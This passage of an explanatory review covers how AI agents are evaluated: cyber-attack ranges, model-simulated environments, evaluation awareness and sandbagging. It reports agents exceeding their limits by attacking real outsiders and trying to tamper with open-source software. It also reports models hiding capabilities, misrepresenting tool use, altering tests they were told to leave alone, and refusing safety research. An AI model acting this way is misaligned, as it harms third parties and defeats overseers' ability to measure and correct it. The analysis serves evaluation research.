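Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings evidently don't separate these two groups well. The ratings can only be predictions, because nobody knows in advance how a model could break into a product with no planted weakness. The company says it corrects the ratings afterwards using the solutions that models find. It also advises readers to judge a model by the whole set of challenges rather than by any single one.

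Some FrontierCyber challenges may also have no solution. If half of the 226 were impossible, Astra's 38% success rate would mean that it solved 76% of the solvable ones. The builder of a capture-the-flag task knows that a solution exists, so an agent that fails has missed it, whereas an agent that fails in FrontierCyber may simply have faced a secure product. Failures are therefore weaker evidence of how much skill the model lacks, but they still show that it didn't break into a given product with a given budget.

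Real products also change. A weakness unknown in June may be public by September, so a model tested then could look it up. The manufacturer may also have fixed it, which would make the challenge harder. Irregular therefore considers comparisons fair only if the models faced the same version of the test at about the same time. An emulated network with old software is less like a current company's network, but an evaluator can give the same test to models years apart.

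Even here, accuracy depends on the settings. Astra found a weakness in a common browser that let it run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the protection that normally confines such code. A complete attack on an ordinary browser would also have required a second weakness to get past that protection. The result is evidence that Astra could carry out one part of the attack, but the test didn't show whether it could have done the other.

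Irregular's simpler tests show that the gap between Sol and Astra depends on what is tested. On short tasks that simulate attacks on networks, Sol already succeeded 94% of the time, so Astra could do only slightly better, at 100%. On short tasks in evading detection, they scored 51% and 52%. The evasion results suggest that Astra's advantage could be much smaller where defenders are watching for attacks, though short tasks are limited evidence about whole attacks. A customer who saw only the FrontierCyber results might miss this and conclude that Astra was more than twice as dangerous to every company. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

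### Ten runs that reached outsiders

When an agent can use the open internet, evaluators don't have to simulate it. In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents this access while comparing an existing range with a new one, so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI also had the developers' misuse filters turned off to measure the most the models could do.

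UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unauthorised actions outside the test, directed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project, and a maintainer stopped it. UK AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

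The agents had not escaped the sandbox, which kept them away from the institute's other systems as intended. The evaluators had deliberately given them internet access, without specific instructions about how they could use it. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the agents' instructions did identify the networks to attack and named several systems as out of bounds. None of the actions by OpenAI's model was necessary to complete the task.

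In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. These runs are poor evidence of what an agent would do when it has a legitimate way to succeed. UK AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the agents' behavior, because they acted similarly in some runs where they had the information they needed.

The figure of 10 in 122 is also not a general rate of misbehaviour. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 in which it took part, and much of the activity came from a single agent pursuing one plan. The runs were not independent, because one agent left offers of cooperation online and later agents found and used what it had left. If the evaluators had repeated the test a month later, the result might have depended on whether someone had removed this material.

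RAND had the same problem when one model benefited from another's progress on the same target, but RAND could have reset its machines. The problem is harder to solve when agents can reach the internet. UK AISI could reset its range between runs, but it needed help from GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, to remove what the agents had left there.

### A fictional name that belonged to somebody

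At about the same time, Irregular discovered that agents had reached the internet by accident. It had told the models that they were in a simulated environment without internet access, but a set-up error had left the environment connected. According to OpenAI, the fictional target in one task happened to have the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. Irregular paused the evaluations and has found no effects beyond the site's own data.

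A mock company usually misrepresents the real world by leaving something out. In this case, the model had access to the real world but was told that it didn't. If that had been true, the model's actions would have been harmless, so the incident provides little evidence that it was willing to attack outsiders.

A realistic name makes a test look more real but doesn't change how its machines respond. An evaluator could avoid such coincidences by using website endings like ".example" and ".test", which are reserved so that nobody can own a site under them, but the ending reveals to the agent that the company is fictional. She could also buy the realistic name, or make sure that the connection to the internet is closed, which she should do in any case.

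One mistake affected several companies because they used the same evaluator. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents connected with Irregular's environment. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that an incident at Meta had the same origin. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. A shared environment makes results easier to compare between developers, but a flaw in it can affect all of them. A flaw that inflated scores, for example, could lead every developer to overestimate its models' abilities.

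### Whether live access is worth the risk

Irregular still considers internet access necessary for a full test of what models can do in cybersecurity, according to Johnson (2026) in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. There is a good argument for this, since real attackers can look up manuals and download tools. A closed environment is harder in this respect, so an agent that fails there might still succeed with internet access.

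Live internet access matters most for claims that an agent can't do something and for estimates of how often it would succeed. An evaluator doesn't need it to show that an agent can complete an attack, because an agent that succeeds without the internet would be unlikely to do worse with it. Comparing two models doesn't usually require it either, unless one is much better at using what it finds online.

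Even for these claims, a mock company connected to the real internet is still unrealistic, because it lacks the suppliers, customers and former employees whom an attacker could find online for a real company. An agent that searches for them finds nothing, or finds strangers with similar names. Internet access can also make a test too easy. As Ghanem points out, people publish solutions to public capture-the-flag tasks, whereas few companies publish instructions for breaking into their systems.

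People outside the test have not agreed to take part, and more runs expose them to more risk. If 8% of runs led to an unauthorised action, as in UK AISI's test, and the runs were independent, 20 runs would have an 82% chance of producing at least one. Yet 20 runs can only estimate a success rate of about 50% to within roughly 22 percentage points. A more precise estimate would require more runs, which would almost certainly affect some outsiders. That would be hard to justify if another team couldn't reproduce the estimate.

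Agents can get much of the benefit without an open connection. Liu and colleagues gave their agents a machine with common attack tools and let them install more. An evaluator could similarly provide a saved copy of manuals and software libraries, which would also be the same for every model. UK AISI is now building finer controls on what its agents can reach and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Johnson reports that Irregular also plans better monitoring and will assume in future that an agent may go beyond its task.

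The owner of a system can also test a close copy of it. UK AISI did this when it let models look for weaknesses in its cloud platform. It used a staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, which had the same detection systems and defences as the live version. This gives an evaluator realistic defensive tools without involving outsiders. It works only for organisations that maintain such a copy, and Ghanem doubts that many do, because keeping one up to date takes time that engineers would rather spend on security.

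A software library or staging copy contains no people whom an agent might try to deceive. In a later evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI used simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket. Evaluators can repeat such a test as often as they like, and no real person has to read the agent's messages. But a real maintainer had seen through the agent's attempt in July, and a simulated one might have been easier or harder to fool.

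## Environments played by a language model

An evaluator can describe a setting in a prompt and have a language model, here called the *simulator*, write whatever the agent would see. For example, the simulator can play an open-source maintainer whom the agent tries to deceive, as well as the maintainer's mail server, website and files, so the evaluator doesn't have to install any software.

### How the simulator replaces a real system

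1. The evaluator writes a scenario, which lists the agent's tools and any facts the agent can discover.
2. The agent takes an action, such as listing the files in a folder.
3. A program sends the simulator the scenario, all earlier actions and replies, and the new action.
4. The simulator writes a plausible reply, and the program passes it to the agent as if the tool had produced it.
5. The program adds the action and the reply to the history, and the cycle repeats.

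A real computer stores its state $s_t$ at each step $t$. When the agent takes action $a_t$, the computer returns a reply $O(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state $T(s_t, a_t)$. The simplest model-played environment stores no state, so the model has to infer it from the scenario $d$ and the history $h_t$. The model picks a reply $o$ with probability $q(o \mid d, h_t, a_t)$.

An environment played by a language model has no fixed level of detail, because the model generates most details only when the agent looks for them. A simulated company has no particular emails until the agent opens a mailbox, and it has hundreds once the agent has opened fifty. When people build an environment by hand, they can waste work on details the agent never looks at, and this approach avoids some of that waste.

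The detail a language model produces can be realistic without being accurate. In the real network, agent B had a 20% chance of finding the administrator's password by searching ten workstations. If the model simulating the network isn't given the password's location, it may invent a password in response to any search. If it does so in 30% of searches, agent B succeeds in 97% of runs, and if it never does, agent B always fails. The replies look equally realistic in both cases, so the evaluator would have to repeat the search many times and compare how often the password is found with the frequency in real networks.

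Comparisons between agents suffer too. Two agents that act differently also face different companies, and so may the same agent on its second attempt.

### A folder that changes

Suppose an agent lists the files in a finance folder, and the simulator invents three: a budget, notes.txt and a payroll file of 48,000 bytes. When the agent opens the payroll file, the simulator writes 20 rows of about 50 characters each. A real 48,000-byte file would have nearly a thousand such rows.

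The agent then opens notes.txt, where the simulator has written that the backup password is in a file called backup.cfg in the same folder. When the agent lists the folder again, the simulator has to contradict either the note, by leaving out backup.cfg, or the first listing, by including it. On a real computer, somebody might have created the file between the two listings, but nobody in this scenario did.

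Suppose the agent deletes a payroll file. Forty commands later, it lists the folder again, and the simulator copies its first listing, which includes the deleted file. The agent may waste steps deleting the file again, or take the contradiction as a sign that it is being tested.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) call this last error, the loss of an earlier change, *state drift*. They tested seven frontier models as simulators under much easier conditions, giving each model the complete current state and the tool's program code and asking it to predict only one reply and the resulting changes. They ran the code to get the right answers for 400 such cases.

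The seven models predicted the state correctly at least 97% of the time when an action shouldn't have changed anything, but all did far worse when several values had to change at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the new state correctly in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven or more.

The model's replies were often right even when the state was wrong. When the state needed one or two changes, 80% of the replies matched the real ones exactly, so in at least 58% of cases the reply was correct but the state was wrong. For example, an agent might read that a payment had gone through while the simulated balance stayed the same. An evaluator who read only the replies would miss most of the errors in the state. However, the scoring was strict, and some updates depended on information the model couldn't always know, such as the computer's clock.

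One remedy is to track the state separately. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), one model keeps a record of the state, and the simulated tools base their replies on it. When a weaker model kept the record, the rate of invented tool output rose from 1.3% to 3.6%. Removing facts from the scenario also raised the rate, which suggests that simulators invent more when the evaluator specifies less. Even rare errors add up over a long run, as the small errors per step did in the 32-step attack.

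Another remedy is to write the replies in advance. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls its environment "high-fidelity", although none of its 53 tools actually runs. Instead, people refined a set of tool outputs for each task, and a program selects the one that best matches the agent's request. Every agent draws on the same facts, but the level of detail is fixed again, and a request that nobody anticipated may have no suitable reply.

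### ToolEmu and the failures it flagged

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, credit ToolEmu with pioneering model-played environments in 2023. Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu to measure how often agents cause harm by accident, such as by sending money to the wrong account. They had GPT-4 simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. A test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox.

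Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged were real-world risks. Li, Fung and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% a "false positive rate", but that term usually means the share of harmless runs that a test wrongly flags, not the share of flags that were wrong. The 31.2% figure doesn't show whether the test overstates or understates the risk overall.

For example, suppose ToolEmu flags 250 of 1,000 runs as failures, and about 172 of those flags are valid. If the other 750 runs contain no failures, the true failure rate is about 17%, and the measured 25% is too high. If 75 of those 750 runs would have failed with real tools, the true rate is almost the same as the measured 25%, even though nearly a third of the flags are wrong.

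### Code for the files and a model for the people

The failures in the finance folder occurred because a language model was doing a job that an ordinary file system does reliably. To avoid such failures, *AutoControl Arena* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the environment in two. Executable code handles whatever must follow fixed rules, such as files and databases, so a deleted file stays deleted. A language model writes the rest, such as coworkers' replies.

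The code is also written by an AI system, which turns a description of a risk into a working environment and checks it for errors before the test. The code makes the environment consistent, but not necessarily accurate. For example, if the generated login system never locks accounts, that flaw will be present in every run.

To find out whether the results carry over, the researchers compared 10 scenarios in the simulated environment with 10 in what they call the real world. They ran 10 trials per scenario in each setting, 200 in total. The agent's misbehavior rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.87.

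The "real-world" arm was manual red-teaming, in which people deliberately probe a system for bad behaviour, so the researchers compared one test with another rather than with agents doing ordinary work. With 10 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.53 to 0.97. The individual rates are also imprecise, since five misbehaviours in 10 trials are compatible with a true rate between 19% and 81%. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation may be higher than the measured 0.87.

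The correlation means that scenarios which provoked more misbehaviour in the simulation also tended to provoke more in the manual tests. As in the robot studies, a correlation can be high even if all the simulated rates are too low. This one compares scenarios, so it doesn't show that the simulation would rank several agents correctly.

Most importantly, the comparison covered how often agents behaved badly (their risk rates), not what they were capable of. An agent that decides to copy a confidential file has misbehaved even if the copying would have failed. The result therefore supports using such environments to look for bad behaviour, but it provides almost no evidence that an attack that works in one would work on a real network.

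### Simulated customers and real ones

If code handles the files, the environment's accuracy depends largely on how well a language model plays people. Two studies in 2026 tested this with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes orders or flights for a customer normally played by a language model.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

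The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give all their details at once, whereas a real customer might give only a first name and say they want to return something. They were also more polite and complained less when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o was the simulator, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of those from people.

More capable models did not reliably play customers more realistically. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions. In a small trial, telling another simulator how people behave made some of its habits more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its effect on the agent's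 success rate became less realistic.

Simulated people can make a task easier or harder than real people do, so an evaluator can't treat an agent's success rate with them as an upper limit. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks according to how often an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

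The underestimate on the hardest tasks comes partly from how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. The selection method doesn't explain the overestimate on the moderate tasks, because the agent's average over all the shopping tasks was about 68%, and chance alone would tend to move a repeat measurement up towards that average. The exact figures deserve little weight, however, because there were only three tasks at each level.

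Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulator also represented speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent succeeded less often. Designers of a simulated user therefore need to decide which population it represents, just as designers of a simulated network need to decide what kind of company it represents.

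The people in both studies were also playing a role, and neither study shows how a simulated security engineer would compare with a real one. But excessive cooperation would be a serious flaw in a test of deception. If a simulated employee hands over a password because the agent asked politely, the agent's success is weak evidence that a suspicious employee would do the same.

### Do more realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

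Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed 40 benchmarks of agent safety and sorted them by how realistic their environments are. ToolEmu was the only one in which a language model played the tools. Another 34 used simplified or isolated tools, four ran real tools in containers, and one used live websites. They found that reported rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks. If so, evaluators who rely on model-played environments would systematically underestimate the danger.

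The main evidence for this finding is a comparison of two benchmarks. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) ran real tools in containers and found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks where the user meant no harm. The figure for ToolEmu is 23.9%.

These numbers aren't directly comparable. The 23.9% is for the safest agent in ToolEmu, whereas the OpenAgentSafety figure is a range across seven models, so the fair comparison is between 23.9% and 50%. The two papers also used different tasks and models from different years. OpenAgentSafety counts only the tasks in which the agent got far enough to face the risk. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of those tasks, with harmless and malicious requests combined. But it never reached the risk in about 40% of all tasks, so its unsafe rate across all of them was about 30%, not far from ToolEmu's 23.9%.

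The remaining gap is smaller than the differences that other factors can cause within a single environment:

| What changed | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Ma and colleagues' environment | Refusals of harmful tasks ranged from 16% to 78% |
| Whether the agent had to choose its own tools | The same, with one Qwen model | Refusals rose from 27% to 70% when researchers chose the tools |
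| The user's intentions | OpenAgentSafety, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Unsafe behaviour was 30% with malicious users and 86% with harmless ones |
| The scoring method | OpenAgentSafety, with o3-mini | Unsafe behaviour was 32% by fixed rules and 73% by a model's judgement |
| The pressure on the agent | AutoControl Arena, average of several models | Misbehaviour rose from 22% to 55% |

Differences in models, tasks and scoring could therefore explain the whole gap between ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety. Agent-SafetyBench, also in the survey, is a counterexample. It uses simulated tools, but the 16 agents it tested behaved safely only 30.4% of the time on average, worse than most results from the containers.

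An experiment elsewhere in the survey gives better evidence for the finding because it ran the same models on several benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, hide hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. Attacks on Kimi K2.5 succeeded 97% of the time in AgentDojo, which the survey classes as containerised, and never in the less realistic InjecAgent. For Grok 4.20, the rates were 40% and 2%. Differences between models can't explain these gaps, but differences between the benchmarks' attacks and tasks could. AgentDojo's classification is also doubtful, since another table in the survey describes its environment as a simulation of tool use.

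Li, Fung and colleagues suggest that agents may look safe in a crude environment because they aren't capable enough to do damage. But realism could just as easily make agents look safer. In OpenAgentSafety, agents often failed to log in to a realistic website or download a file, so they never got far enough to do harm. OpenAgentSafety is also only partly more realistic than ToolEmu, because language models play the simulated colleagues and customers.

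To test the finding properly, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks, with the same scoring, once with real tools and once with simulated ones. Until someone does, the survey is good reason to distrust comparisons between benchmarks, but little reason to assume that model-played environments always make agents look safer.

### What they can show about capability

The simulator invents only the consequences of the agent's actions. An evaluator can therefore still learn what the agent decides or writes when it sees a given text, but learns much less about what the same action would do to a real machine.

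Suppose a server has a flaw that an attacker can exploit only by sending exactly 264 bytes before a certain address. An agent sends 260, which would fail on the real server. A simulator can't determine this without working through the program's memory byte by byte, and it may report that the agent has taken control because the attempt resembles a typical successful attack. It may also reject a correct attack that looks unfamiliar. The agent's success rate in the simulation could therefore be higher or lower than its success rate on the real server.

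Password cracking has a similar problem. Computers usually store a password as a *hash*, a string calculated from it, and attackers guess passwords until one produces the same string. If the simulator makes up a string that looks like a hash, no ordinary guess will match it, so an agent that could have cracked the real password in a minute will fail.

A simulator is even less suitable for testing whether an agent can discover unknown weaknesses. The flaw that agents found in ComfyUI was in its code before anyone knew about it. A simulator without that code can only invent a flaw, and finding an invented flaw doesn't show that the agent could find a real one.

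Small departures from the real format also matter. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with real ones and found that a baseline simulator gave generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. An attacker may need those codes to work out what software is running. When Liu, Hui and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a simulator, it often returned the text of an error message without the structure around it. A person could still read the message, but an attack script that relies on the structure might stop working.

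Model-played environments are better suited to claims about how an agent plans and makes choices. An evaluator could give the simulator a fixed list of facts about a company and test whether the agent recognises which machine to attack next, or remembers a password it saw 30 steps earlier. The evaluator could also compare two models this way, preferably with several simulators to check that the ranking doesn't depend on one of them.

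A tester can get some evidence that an agent cannot carry out an attack by having the simulator let every reasonable attempt succeed. If the agent still can't put the steps of the attack in order, a lack of technical skill isn't the reason. The tester would have to check the logs for contradictions, since an agent may also fail because a file that existed earlier has disappeared.

To show that an agent can carry out an attack, an evaluator needs the real software. She can run it on virtual machines and use the language model only to simulate the employees, or she can take the agent's commands from a run in which the model simulated the software and repeat them on a real system in a sandbox. The repeated run is informative only until a real reply differs from the simulated one in a way that matters, because the agent might have acted differently if it had seen the real reply.

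## Agents that notice the test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, for instance because a deleted file has reappeared. A flaw in the simulation, the agent's awareness of the test, and a change in its behaviour can each occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse. Agent B's searches wrongly came back empty, but this gave it no reason to suspect a test. Another agent might recognise a test immediately and behave no differently.

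Suppose an agent misuses an administrator's password at a rate of $m_1$ when it believes that it is in a test, and $m_0$ when it believes that the situation is real. Let $b_E$ be its chance of believing that it is being tested when it is in the test environment, and $b_T$ the same chance in the target setting. If the two settings are otherwise alike, the measured rate of misuse differs from the real rate by

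$$[b_E m_1 + (1-b_E)m_0] - [b_T m_1 + (1-b_T)m_0] = (b_E - b_T)(m_1 - m_0).$$

For example, an agent might suspect a test in 80% of test runs and 5% of real ones, and misuse the password 2% of the time when suspicious and 20% when not. The misuse rate would be 5.6% in testing but 19.1% in real use. The error disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings or if its suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, so the evaluator doesn't need an agent that never suspects a test.

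### Realism as a guessing game

Nobody can observe $b_E$ directly, so researchers usually measure how hard it is to tell a test from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) show a language model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test. A rate of 50% means the model does no better than chance, and 0% means it always picks the transcript from real use.

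An older method has the judge rate one transcript at a time. Needham and colleagues used it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues repeated it with 500 chat conversations and 37 open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). They scored each model by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that Needham and colleagues had reported for people.

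Many of these models were probably recognising the format of a test rather than its purpose. Nayan and colleagues also used some real requests that looked like benchmark questions and some test questions that looked like casual chat. With these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and one version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, hardly better than guessing.

Stronger models recognise ordinary tests much more easily. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts from six groups of standard tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of each group as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning often mentioned obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

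### Why realism is neither accuracy nor detail

Suppose an evaluator copies all 200 of a company's machines exactly, except that one is named "eval-target-01". The copy responds to every attack as the real network would, but the agent can tell at once that it is in a test. Renaming the machine solves the problem and barely changes the network's accuracy or level of detail. The agent may not suspect a test in the detailed but wrong network, where the shared password opens 120 machines instead of 20, because it doesn't know how many machines the password should open.

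Kissane and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge realism, and it sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. When it compared real transcripts with each other, it rated those with harmful requests the least realistic.

The work at OpenAI includes an opposite case. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, kept the beginning of each, and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the results as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. But when the researchers used this method to predict how GPT-5.4 would behave after release, they greatly underestimated one behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error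 to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, though these differences evidently didn't make the conversations look like tests.

### What models say about being tested

The easiest way to look for evaluation awareness is to search a model's reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test". In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on awareness, and a model's ability to identify tests when asked as closer to an upper bound. The two measures can differ widely. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, but when Williams and colleagues showed the transcripts to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 99.99% of the transcripts as tests.

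Counting how often models mention a possible test can also give the wrong ranking of their ability to recognize one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet when asked to distinguish these scenarios from real work, Opus was slightly better at it.

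Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models said with their internal activity. In every model's activity, they found a signal that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested, and the correlation between the signal and stated awareness stayed below 0.19. The signal may partly reflect the format of the prompts, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested without saying so. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one that researchers trained to do so.

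An evaluator who rewrites a scenario until the model stops saying it is a test can't be sure whether the model no longer recognizes the test or just doesn't mention it. Anthropic used this kind of rewriting to improve Petri, its open-source auditing tool, in which one model plays the user and simulates the tools for the model being tested.

Frequent remarks about being tested are still a good reason for caution. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The decision seems sensible, though the evaluator might have assessed a model that noticed just as often but didn't mention it.

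### Whether noticing changes behaviour

*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how much models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers began each prompt with a note saying it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell greatly in almost all the models they tried. Without the note, models that mentioned being evaluated also tended to show less bias, but this is weaker evidence because whatever prompted the remark might also have changed the answer. Adding the note avoids that problem, although telling a model about a test is not quite the same as the model noticing one itself.

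A note can also affect a model for reasons unrelated to testing. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. The claim that the situation was real shouldn't have had this effect if the models were more careful only because they believed they were being tested. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes them more cautious.

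Studies that edit a model's reasoning have produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar edits had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

Researchers can also make an evaluation more realistic and see whether behaviour changes. Kissane and colleagues did this with programming tasks. Each task had a test that was impossible to pass, and the user had told the model not to alter it. The added realism didn't significantly change how likely Sonnet 4.5 was to alter the test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made a wider range of audits more realistic, concerning behaviour increased in three models and decreased in GPT-5.5.

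Because the situations also changed, the decrease in GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour doesn't show that lower suspicion made it behave better. In the original audits, much of this behaviour consisted of drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator after it found evidence of wrongdoing and couldn't reach anyone responsible. In the more realistic audits it could reach a person, so it raised its concerns with that person instead. The formula at the start of the section assumes that the two settings differ only in how suspicious they make the agent, which wasn't true of these audits.

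### Withheld effort

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can directly undermine claims about what it would do outside the test. Claims about what it can do are less vulnerable, because capability tasks such as capture-the-flag are obviously tests and evaluators usually tell the agent to try its hardest. An agent also can't fake a skill it lacks, so a genuine success is still good evidence of capability.

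A failure is less informative if the agent might not have tried. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses the term *sandbagging* for a model's concealment of its true capabilities. Suppose an agent can carry out an attack 60% of the time, but recognises the test in 90% of runs and then fails on purpose. Its score would be 6%, even if every machine in the test network were a perfect copy of a real one. Of the five kinds of claim, "it cannot do it" is therefore the most vulnerable to sandbagging, which also makes comparisons and estimated success rates less reliable.

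According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), cues about an evaluation's consequences can lead models to underperform, even without any training in deception. The paper cites earlier work in which frontier models did worse after a prompt led them to believe that high capability would result in unlearning or shutdown.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to use harmless questions to test whether a model holds back when told that its dangerous capabilities are being evaluated. The model first answers the questions without any special context. The researchers then repeat the ones it got right, with a note presenting each as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation called the Research Sabotage Assessment Battery. Since the model has already shown that it can answer these questions, a lower score could mean that it is holding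 back. But some decline is likely anyway, because a model that gets each question right 90% of the time will miss about 10% of the repeated questions by chance. Evaluators should therefore also repeat the questions without the note for comparison.

Refusals also lower the score but are easier to find in the logs. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their simulated AI company, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with the safety research. An evaluator can report runs with refusals separately instead of counting them as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

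Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers overstate the reliability of their alignment assessments, partly because models could plausibly withhold effort without anyone noticing. This is a fair objection to any argument that relies on a low score, but it shows only that models might withhold effort, not how often they do.

For some claims about misuse, an agent that thinks it is in an exercise may be more representative of real use. A criminal can tell a model that the hospital network it is attacking was built for training. If this makes the model more cooperative, an evaluator who wants to know what a criminal could achieve should tell the model the same thing.

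### Mistaking reality for a test

An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulated one, as the model that attacked the real namesake of its fictional target apparently did. UK AISI can't yet say how far the agents in its own July 2026 incident believed they were in a fictional scenario, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

An agent that suspects a test may be more careful, or it may be less careful because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented a task as real or hypothetical. The model firmly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. So $m_1$ in the formula can be higher than $m_0$. In that case, a test that the agent recognizes would exaggerate how badly it behaves in reality, and a real system would be in more danger if the agent mistook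 it for a test.

How often a model mistakes ordinary use for a test depends on how one measures it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, but it reasoned that its alignment was being evaluated in only 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues say that the 5.4% figure largely reflects users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

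An evaluator can safely study what happens when an agent mistakes a real environment for a simulation. She runs the agent twice in the same closed mock company, telling it once that the company is real and once that it is simulated. If the agent ignores its limits more often when told the company is simulated, its compliance depends on its own judgement of what is real, which may be wrong.

### Whether more detail hides the test

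Adding detail can make a mock company look more real, but it also gives the agent more opportunities to find contradictions. If each invented detail has a 1% chance of noticeably contradicting something the agent has already seen, an agent that examines 50 details has a 39% chance of finding at least one contradiction, and one that examines 200 has an 87% chance.

Kissane and colleagues saw both effects when they gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The judge flagged tests as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more to keep track of. Overall, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

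Other researchers have used real material more directly. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions short and had a model continue them for up to three exchanges, playing the user and the tools. Williams and colleagues gave their tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' main experiment, which supplied no real material, the auditor drafted several versions of each action and revised them with feedback from a copy of the model under test. The copy then chose the most realistic version.

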